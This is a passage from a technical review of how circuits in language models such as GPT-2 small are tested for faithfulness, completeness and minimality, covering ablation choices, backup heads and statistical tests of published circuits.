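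Their remedy is to search in both directions and combine the results. They label an edge AND if only spoiling finds it, OR if only repairing finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks: indirect objects, completing a range of years, and matching a pronoun to a singular or plural noun. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by spoiling alone, and the difference was greatest for the gradient-based method. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds, as one would expect if the standard methods had been choosing arbitrarily among OR branches.

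On the indirect-object task, the OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This pattern fits the idea that OR branches are interchangeable copies.

The labels are less reliable than the logic of the toy network, partly because they depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the repairing search keeps far fewer than the spoiling search, many ADDER edges appear only in the spoiling results and are mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues keep the numbers equal to limit this error. Their analysis also assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. In the network P AND (Q OR R), spoiling Q or R alone has no effect, and neither does repairing either one while P is still corrupted. Single patches in either direction would therefore miss Q and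 R.

### Minimality

Wang and colleagues count a circuit as minimal if every component *v* in it makes a difference in some situation. For each *v* there must be a set *K* of other components in the circuit for which the *minimality score*

|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|

is large. The researcher ablates *K* in the circuit, then ablates *v* as well, and measures the further change. For A1 in the four-part circuit, *K* can be empty, since ablating A1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Ablating A3 makes no difference while A4 is on, so the researcher chooses *K* = {A4}. Ablating A3 then also lowers the output from 2 to 1. By this definition, the circuit with all four parts is both complete and minimal.

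Completeness has to hold for every *K*, but minimality requires only one suitable *K* for each component. Searching more subsets can therefore overturn a claim of completeness but only strengthen a claim of minimality. Researchers also choose how large the minimality score must be. Wang and colleagues accepted components that changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of the model's average, or about 0.04.

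"Minimality" has other meanings. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that some authors call minimality "sparsity", which Chen and colleagues measure as the circuit's share of the model's edges. But a circuit with 1% of the edges can still contain useless edges.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades, all defined by what a circuit can lose and still be faithful:

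- *Quasi-minimal*: there is at least one component that it cannot lose.
- *Locally minimal*: it cannot lose any single component.
- *Subset-minimal*: it cannot lose any group of components either.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no faithful circuit has fewer components.

The circuit with all four toy parts reaches only the first grade, because it still outputs 2 without A3. The circuit {A1, A2, A3} reaches all four grades. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would thus discard a part that completeness requires, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition allows that part.

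Many researchers do not claim minimality. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that circuit papers typically test only whether a set of components is sufficient, not whether it is the smallest such set. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the minimality requirement because earlier work had shown that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable.

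### Objections to the 2022 definitions

In a LessWrong post from a 2023–24 research training programme, Niels and Iván argue that Wang and colleagues' formulas do not always match the ideas behind them. They first object that faithfulness is just the special case of completeness in which *K* is empty. An unfaithful circuit therefore also fails the completeness test, and that failure may add no new information. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things.

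Their other main objections rest on a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. One node, T, performs the task perfectly. The second always outputs +1 and the third always outputs −1, so they cancel. Setting only one of these constants to zero makes the sum wrong, and the task score *F* falls from 1 to 0. If both are set to zero, the sum is still T's output and the network performs the task as before.

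| Circuit | *F* | Complete under knockout? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| T, +1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| T | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The circuit {T, +1} is incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete, which is odd if "incomplete" means that something is missing. Adding the −1 node would also make it complete, so one could say that node is missing. But the score doesn't show which repair to make, and the smaller circuit is clearly the better explanation.

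The three-node circuit counts as minimal because ablating any one node ruins the output, even though the two constant nodes do nothing useful together. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should compute minimality scores for groups of nodes as well as single ones. Group scores would solve the problem here, since ablating both constant nodes together changes nothing, regardless of which other nodes have been ablated. They would not exclude A3 or A4 from the earlier circuit, because each still matters when the other is off.

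Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely we divide the network. The circuit is minimal when the two constants are separate nodes, but not when they are a single node, because ablating that node has no effect. Niels and Iván find this backwards, since a finer division should reveal more parts that can be removed.

The example assumes zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace each constant with itself and leave the output unchanged. The same problem could still arise if two components had varying outputs that cancelled, because ablating one would leave the other's variation uncancelled.

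### Should a complete explanation include dormant backups?

In the four-part network, A3 and A4 are both on during an ordinary run, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute little until someone ablates the name movers. Niels and Iván represent this as a node that suppresses its own backup. A circuit without the backup fails the knockout test, since ablating the main node damages the circuit but not the model. Niels and Iván describe requiring circuits to include backups as a debatable design decision.

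The case against including backup components is that a circuit should explain how the intact model produces its output. If a component does almost nothing in ordinary runs and matters only when the experimenter ablates another, listing it beside the name movers misdescribes those ordinary runs. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backup behaviour fits poorly with the usual attempts to define a circuit. They add that backups tend to compensate only partly, with one study finding that they restored about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating a main component that adds 1 to the logit difference would then still lower the difference by 0.3, so researchers could often find that component without knowing about its backup.

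Backups are most worth including when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who disables the listed components to stop an unwanted behaviour needs to know which components will take over. Components that are inactive on the test prompts may also be active on others. Barez and colleagues suggest that parts outside a circuit may handle edge cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a minimal explanation can omit a pathway that operates only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

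The two sides are answering different questions. Dormant backups have to be included when predicting what will happen after an ablation, but not when describing how the model handled these prompts. Wang and colleagues list the backups as a separate type and state when those backups act, so their circuit can serve both purposes.

The knockout score responds to backups specifically, not just to the size of the circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) started from an indirect-object circuit without backups, which had an incompleteness score of 0.474. Adding the eight heads its method ranked as the most likely backups reduced the score to 0.236, while adding eight random heads gave 0.499.

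Finding no backup is harder to interpret. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, removed each circuit's edges and ran the same discovery method on the rest of the graph. In all four models, the new circuits had a faithfulness near zero. The paper acknowledges that the search might have missed a backup that was spread over many edges or that required a different dataset or objective to find. The search could also miss a backup that depends on part of the removed circuit, as R depends on P. The backup name movers may be an example, since Chen and colleagues found that these heads receive input from several S-inhibition heads, which the main name movers also rely on.

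## The choices that define an intervention test

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by running the model on ordinary prompts and replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with averages at chosen token positions. Miller and colleagues break such experiments down into six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to alter nodes, edges or paths, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or its complement. The options they list allow 384 combinations, though not all make sense (inserting zeros can't restore a clean signal, for instance).

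### Granularity

Most circuit studies divide the model into attention heads and MLP layers. Some also split each head's input into queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Others work with neurons, sparse features or whole layers.

The same removal test can give very different results depending on which units it removes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looked for circuits for six tasks in five models, first among heads and MLP layers (234 to 1,188 per model) and then among MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model). With heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

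However, the neuron circuits varied much more between prompts. A median of 3.9% of the neurons in a single-prompt circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task, compared with 88.6% of the heads and MLP layers. So the circuits of heads and MLP layers apply to most prompts but are hardly specific to the task, while a circuit of neurons may describe only a few of the prompts.

### Nodes, edges and paths

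Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those components receives. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching A changes the output of C. A might act on C through B, or it might act on C directly while B also reads A and amplifies or partly cancels the signal. Patching whole nodes gives the same results in both cases, but patching the direct edge from A to C has an effect only in the second.

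An edge is only part of a route through the model. If a researcher patches the edge between two MLP layers, the second layer's altered output travels to the logits by every available route, as Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE*. Their method instead changes only the signals passed along one path from input to output.

GPT-2 small has too many paths to test each one. In each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion, even without distinguishing token positions. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold.

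### The replacement value

Besides zeros and means, researchers have used random noise and activity from another prompt. Miller and colleagues call the latter *resample ablation*. An early study of factual recall added noise to the vectors that encode the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping a word on the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the heads behaved as usual and attended to the other name. When they added noise to that word, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

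Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads. This fully repaired the run with the swapped word (a normalised score of 1.04) but only half repaired the noisy one (0.49). They suspect that noise disrupts the heads' normal operation as well as removing information, and they recommend swapping words where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda also generally prefer corrupted prompts to ablation with zeros or means.

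The result also depends on which words the test changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the experiment detected all three.

The score that counts as failure can also depend on whether activations are replaced with a mean or a resampled value. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything is mean-ablated, the model guesses and gets about 33% right. When everything is resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model names that athlete's sport and gets 0% right. The circuit also got 0% under resampling, though the researchers who found it had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport.

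Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tried three replacement values on a model he had trained with GPT-2 small's architecture. For each prediction, he selected a small set of MLP neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's output). He then either removed that set or kept it and replaced everything else.

| Replacement | Removing the set changed the prediction | Keeping only the set preserved it |
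| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Another input | 75% | 3% |

Oskin argues that zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is in the second test. In this model, most of what the components write at a position makes the predicted token less likely, so setting everything outside the circuit to zero also removes most of what would lower that token's probability.

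Other work also suggests that removal tests depend less on the replacement value than tests that keep only the circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts that teach a model to give sums that are one too high. Removing the responsible heads returned the model to ordinary addition whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. A likely reason is that removal tests insert artificial values in a few places, whereas keeping only the circuit requires inserting them almost everywhere.

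In tests that keep only the circuit, the choice of replacement value can change which circuit scores best. Zhang and colleagues scored four circuits for the indirect-object task using three kinds of replacement value. One kind, *optimal ablation*, uses constants trained to keep the output close to the intact model's.

| Circuit | Mean | Another prompt | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
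| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's score is furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest under resampling, which uses activity from another prompt. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the last two circuits by their scores under resampling. Resampling can also give higher scores than mean ablation. On a task about Python code, the integrated-gradients circuit scored 0.842 under resampling and 0.651 under mean ablation.

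### Token positions

A circuit can specify the positions in the prompt where each component matters. In Wang and colleagues' account, the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John" and the name movers at the last word. A researcher can keep each head active only at its specified position or throughout the prompt.

Miller and colleagues tested both options on a circuit that completes docstrings, the comments that describe a Python function's arguments. The circuit's discoverers had specified positions but ignored them when they measured faithfulness. The circuit scored poorly when Miller and colleagues enforced the positions, which suggests that its heads also matter at other positions in the prompt.

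### Direction, and circuit or complement

The last two choices combine into four tests:

| Starting run | What the researcher does | Where | Expected result if the circuit is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Ablates | Circuit | Destroys performance |
| Corrupted | Inserts clean activity | Circuit | Restores performance |
| Clean | Ablates | Complement | Maintains performance |
| Corrupted | Inserts clean activity | Complement | Maintains failure |

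The second and third tests both measure whether the result resembles the intact model, but the second is less strict about connections. If a researcher inserts an S-inhibition head's clean output into a corrupted run, that output reaches every later component as well as the name movers, so the clean signal can flow through edges outside the circuit. If the researcher instead starts from a clean run and ablates every edge outside the circuit, the signal can flow only through the circuit's edges.

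The best set of components can also depend on the test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C, followed by a choice between two words. They measured how far the model's preference shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, with correspondingly fewer Cs. They scored removal by how much of the shift disappeared when they set chosen heads to zero, and recovery by how closely inserting those heads' average outputs from the other condition reproduced the shift.

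When the Cs came first, 12 heads chosen with both goals in mind scored 0.655 on removal and 0.759 on recovery. Another 12, chosen by their estimated individual contributions, did better on removal (0.704) but worse on recovery (0.648). Li and colleagues caution that the rest of the model keeps running during the recovery test, so a high score does not show that the chosen heads could perform the task alone.

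The seven published evaluations that Miller and colleagues compared all differ in at least one of the six choices:

| Subject of the study | Units | Part altered | Value | Positions | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Nodes | Mean | Specific | Ablate complement |
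| Automated discovery (ACDC) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Ranges of years | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate complement |

It is easy to get these descriptions wrong. Miller and colleagues' own appendix describes the docstring test differently, as ablating everything outside the circuit.

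Zhang and Nanda treat the behavioural metric as a further choice and show why it matters with the negative name movers, heads that lower the right name's logit. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Both negative heads stood out when measured by logit difference, but one of them did not when measured by probability.

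### Re-measuring the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues then varied the test of Wang and colleagues' circuit while leaving the circuit itself alone.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activity from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, but not for edges) |
| Treat all token positions alike instead of using the specified ones | Lower |
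| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Start with "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John" (John still gives the drink) | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Across these variations, some scores exceeded 100% and others fell below 0%, where the circuit's output favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the version with edge ablation at specified positions, because it best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed. The median score for that version was well over 100%.

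The effect of the averaging set's size is consistent with the effect of the replacement value. Averaging over a single prompt is the same as resampling, because it uses activity from one other prompt, and enlarging the set moves the test towards a true mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the intact model barely prefers one name, but even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they ask researchers to report the worst case as well.

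### An edge that belongs to only one of two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues checked whether these disagreements arise only because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small. They used Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training. One of them, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

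An edge runs from the model's input to the attention head in its second layer. The only information the head uses from this edge is each character's position. Does the edge belong to the circuit?

- Under zero ablation, the head loses the positions and the output goes wrong, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
- Under resampling, the head receives the positions from another sequence. The third character is in third place in every sequence, so nothing changes and the circuit can do without the edge.

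Both answers are correct for the same model and prompts. A mean could give either answer, depending on how it is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged separately at each position, which would preserve the positional information here, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools its averages over all positions, which would erase it.

The disagreement had already affected a comparison of methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, favours resampling, which replaces activity with activity from another input, on the grounds that zeros and means take the model too far from activity it could have. But Miller and colleagues found that the paper's list of correct edges for the Tracr models contained the edges that zero ablation requires. The three discovery methods in the comparison used or approximated resampling, so they appeared to miss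 edges. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the edges that resampling requires, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

A mismatch between discovery and testing may also explain one of Brunello and colleagues' results. Their method can remove a path's contribution or replace it with the contribution from a counterfactual prompt. They submitted both versions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits with counterfactual prompts. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, removal gave a circuit-model distance of 0.28 and replacement gave 0.02 (0 is best). For Qwen-2.5, a larger model, the distances were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. Brunello and colleagues suspect they had not searched enough of that model's paths to see a difference.

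### Which choices the claim settles

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Some choices, though, follow from the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of edges but tested its nodes. A node test lets any two heads in the circuit communicate, even if the circuit has no edge between them, so a good score is not evidence for the proposed connections. As Miller and colleagues recommend, researchers should test a claim about edges by ablating edges, and a claim about specific positions by ablating at those positions. Similarly, they should test the claim that a circuit is enough by ablating everything outside it, and the claim that the model depends on the circuit by ablating the circuit itself.

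A claim determines the replacement value only if its assumptions are explicit. Miller and colleagues advise using zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to select the right name, given that the model will output one. This advice fits X-Proportion, where the question is whether working out the positions is part of the task.

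Zeros widen the task, but in Oskin's experiment they also removed opposition to the right answer. A researcher could widen the task without zeros by taking replacement activity from sentences in which no name comes next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses a much stricter test, in which the circuit must still work when every part outside it is set to any value that part takes on the model's training text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass than mean ablation. The paper still uses mean ablation, but acknowledges that it can push the model into unnatural states and remove variation that the model relies on.

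Even a precise claim can leave open which replacement value to use. Suppose someone claims that the 26 heads choose the right name, given that some name comes next. Mean ablation and resampling over prompts with three unrelated names both suit this claim, yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resampling. Resampled activity carries particular other names, so the circuit may have to overcome misleading signals as well as manage without help from the rest of the model. The claim does not specify whether it should be able to. Granularity is also partly open. A claim about heads calls for a test on heads, but the behaviour does not determine whether to describe it in terms of heads or neurons.

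Miller and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for the remaining two variations, because neither changes what the circuit has to do. A small averaging set gives a poor estimate of the mean, which more prompts would improve. Averaging percentages instead of dividing averages changes the statistic but not the intervention.

### Activity the model would not normally produce

If the claim doesn't specify the value, one might choose the value that keeps the model closest to its normal activity. Taking activity from a real prompt does not guarantee this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activity is a pair of numbers that always lies within a circle of radius *r* around zero. One prompt produces (*r*, 0) and another (0, *r*). Combining the first number from the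 first prompt with the second number from the second gives (*r*, *r*), which lies √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the circle. A circuit test can likewise produce activity outside the normal range when it combines some heads' outputs from one prompt with other heads' outputs from another.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common kinds of intervention. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. Such a pathway can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that does not affect the output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

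Some researchers now measure how far altered activations depart from the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals (1 means the same direction). But activations from different prompts had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. The paper's better evidence is that interventions at several token positions moved activations about equally far, but only those at one position affected the model's stated confidence.

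*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activity exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much activity usually varies in each direction, and it grows with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activity in 64 dimensions, it is typically about 8, so the library would flag nearly everything unless it rescales the distance. The library then labels a flagged activation pernicious if patching it has at least 10% of the full effect, but patching an important component would also have a large effect.

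Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activity reveals the pernicious cases at all. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

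They scored each detection method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes that relied on a hidden pathway tended to look more normal than the others. Mahalanobis distance did well in some settings and worse than chance in others.

Liu and Chen had more success examining neurons downstream of the intervention. They reran each intervention while holding those neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove neurons outside those ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

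In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a subject–verb agreement task. Liu and Chen had trained that intervention to produce the desired answer without using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary patching may therefore rarely cause this problem, though the check would miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

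## Why published circuits often satisfy neither criterion fully

Circuits often fall short even when researchers test their own circuits with a single chosen procedure. They omit something the model can use, or include something the model can do without. The 26-head circuit is the best-documented case, because Wang and colleagues published the tests it failed as well as those it passed.

### The indirect-object circuit

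In the knockout test of completeness, Wang and colleagues found only small gaps between the circuit and the model when they ablated ten random subsets of heads or whole types of head, but large gaps when they searched for subsets that would produce them. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and ablated the one that widened the gap most. The worst subset it found had an incompleteness score of 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

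One of these subsets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The other subsets Wang and colleagues list also mix several types of head, so the researchers could show that the circuit was incomplete but could not identify what it lacked.

For comparison, they tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup and negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads.

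| Test | 26-head circuit | Naive circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness gap (0 is best) | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Incompleteness, random subsets and whole types | Small | Large |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The naive circuit is more faithful than the larger one. The larger circuit does better on completeness when the experimenter ablates, say, all the name movers, because it contains the heads that take over from them. Both circuits fail the completeness test when a greedy search chooses which heads to ablate.

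Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely did. The largest drop came from ablating one duplicate-token head when the other two were already ablated, which lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the backup heads, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the intact model's logit difference. One name mover passed even though ablating it after the other two *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the minimality score is an absolute value and treats increases and decreases alike.

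### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 0.46 or 1% does not come with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply one. They proposed that an ideal circuit performs as well as the model, that removing it eliminates the model's ability to do the task, and that it has no redundant edges. They then devised a statistical test for each property:

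- *Equivalence*: If the circuit and the model are equally good, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if its share is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the scores of the model without it should be unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same prompts. To see how strong a relation could arise by chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the intact model's scores among the prompts.
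- *Minimality*: Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To obtain edges that are presumably useless, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes one new edge at a time. Removing a genuine edge should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do. One edge that clearly falls short is enough to fail the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of these four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

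| Circuit | Model | Prompts on which the circuit beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a sequence | Tracr | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" so far | Tracr | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | 4 layers, attention only | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
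| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ranges of years | GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that always fell short by a hair would fail. The 24% for the indirect-object circuit is therefore compatible with its recovering most of the logit difference on average. (The procedure also differed from the original one: Shi and colleagues ablated edges and took the replacement activity from prompts with other names.)

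The induction circuit's pass on independence is weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant relation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real one, and their dataset for this circuit had just 40 sequences. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also doubtful. Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in their main results, but they report in an appendix that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges had a significant effect.

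This test, unlike Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality, conflicts with completeness, because it would classify A3 in the four-part network as unnecessary. Some of the edges that fail the test may therefore be redundant copies rather than mistakes.

Shi and colleagues removed edges from circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could discard about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the circuit for ranges of years without making either circuit less faithful.

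Even so, the circuits that failed were much better than chance. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

### Larger models and new samples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the 2022 criteria to the heads that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin when every other head's output was replaced. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so neither matched it. The paper calls the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, and reports the same outcome in two models with three billion parameters. But running the circuit alone tests only its faithfulness. The paper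 describes populations of heads and does not claim to have found a minimal set.

A circuit can also change when researchers repeat the search on a different sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran the same discovery method on every version. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

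Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On the task involving ranges of years, two settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. These circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, but their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges.

Such results might mean that the model contains several adequate circuits, or that the method is noisy. Méloux and colleagues found evidence of noise. When they measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a gradient-based approximation, the variation often exceeded the average effect. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small scored positive in some samples of indirect-object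 prompts and negative in others.

A better estimator can make circuits from different samples somewhat more alike. Integrated gradients gives equal weight to every step between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead weights each step's gradient by how far the edge's activity moved during that step. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients and were about as faithful.

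The low overlap also partly reflects poor circuits. The resampled circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were not good explanations. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, so it could hide a stable core of edges when the surrounding edges vary between circuits.

### Redundancy and self-repair

If a model can do the same job in two ways, a search that alters one component at a time may detect little effect from either, as with the name movers and their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all eleven of these heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

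The paper also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can be the same for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component. Its remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known part of the circuit:

growth = (effect of ablating the head after the known part has gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

A head that is irrelevant, or that matters equally in both conditions, shows zero growth, while a backup shows high growth. Ranking heads by growth scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. After removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the same ranking scored about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

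Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. In eight other models, adding the heads with the highest growth made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads. This method requires the researcher to know part of the circuit in advance. In GPT-2 small, adding the highest-ranked heads removed only about half of the incompleteness, so dormant backups of the name movers do not account for all of it.

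### Searching for small, faithful circuits

Most discovery methods look for the circuit that best reproduces the model's output within a limit on size. Chen and colleagues write the goal as minimizing the distance *D* between the outputs of the model *G* and the circuit *C*, subject to a required sparsity *s*:

minimize *D*(*G* ‖ *C*), subject to 1 − |*C*|/|*G*| ≥ *s*

Here |*C*| and |*G*| are the numbers of edges in *C* and *G*. Neither part of this goal rewards completeness, and the size limit penalizes redundant branches such as A4.

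The two indirect-object circuits are an example of the same problem in a real model. The naive circuit has half as many heads as the more complete one and a smaller faithfulness gap, so a search for small, faithful circuits would select the naive one.

Repairing corrupted runs instead of corrupting clean ones is not enough on its own to satisfy both criteria. Chen and colleagues analysed three families of discovery methods in both directions, and none of the six combinations satisfied both.

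Optimizing the same scores more thoroughly also helps little. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an exact method that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose considerably, but faithfulness hardly improved. They suspect that the edge scores don't match the edges' true importance. We would expect this mismatch if an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present, because a sum of separate scores cannot represent an either-or connection.

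### Too many subsets to test

A large circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so the result depends on how hard researchers look for subsets on which the circuit does badly. Later work has not always included such a search. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which follows the indirect-object circuit through further training, tests completeness by ablating whole types of head, one of the two kinds of subset on which the original circuit looked complete.

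Exhaustive checks are possible when the sets are tiny. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of six language models with 144 heads. In five of them, exactly one pair met the paper's standard for sufficiency. But an exhaustive check of sets of five heads would have to cover about 481 million sets per model. The result also concerns only sufficiency, whereas completeness under knockout requires a comparison after each possible ablation.

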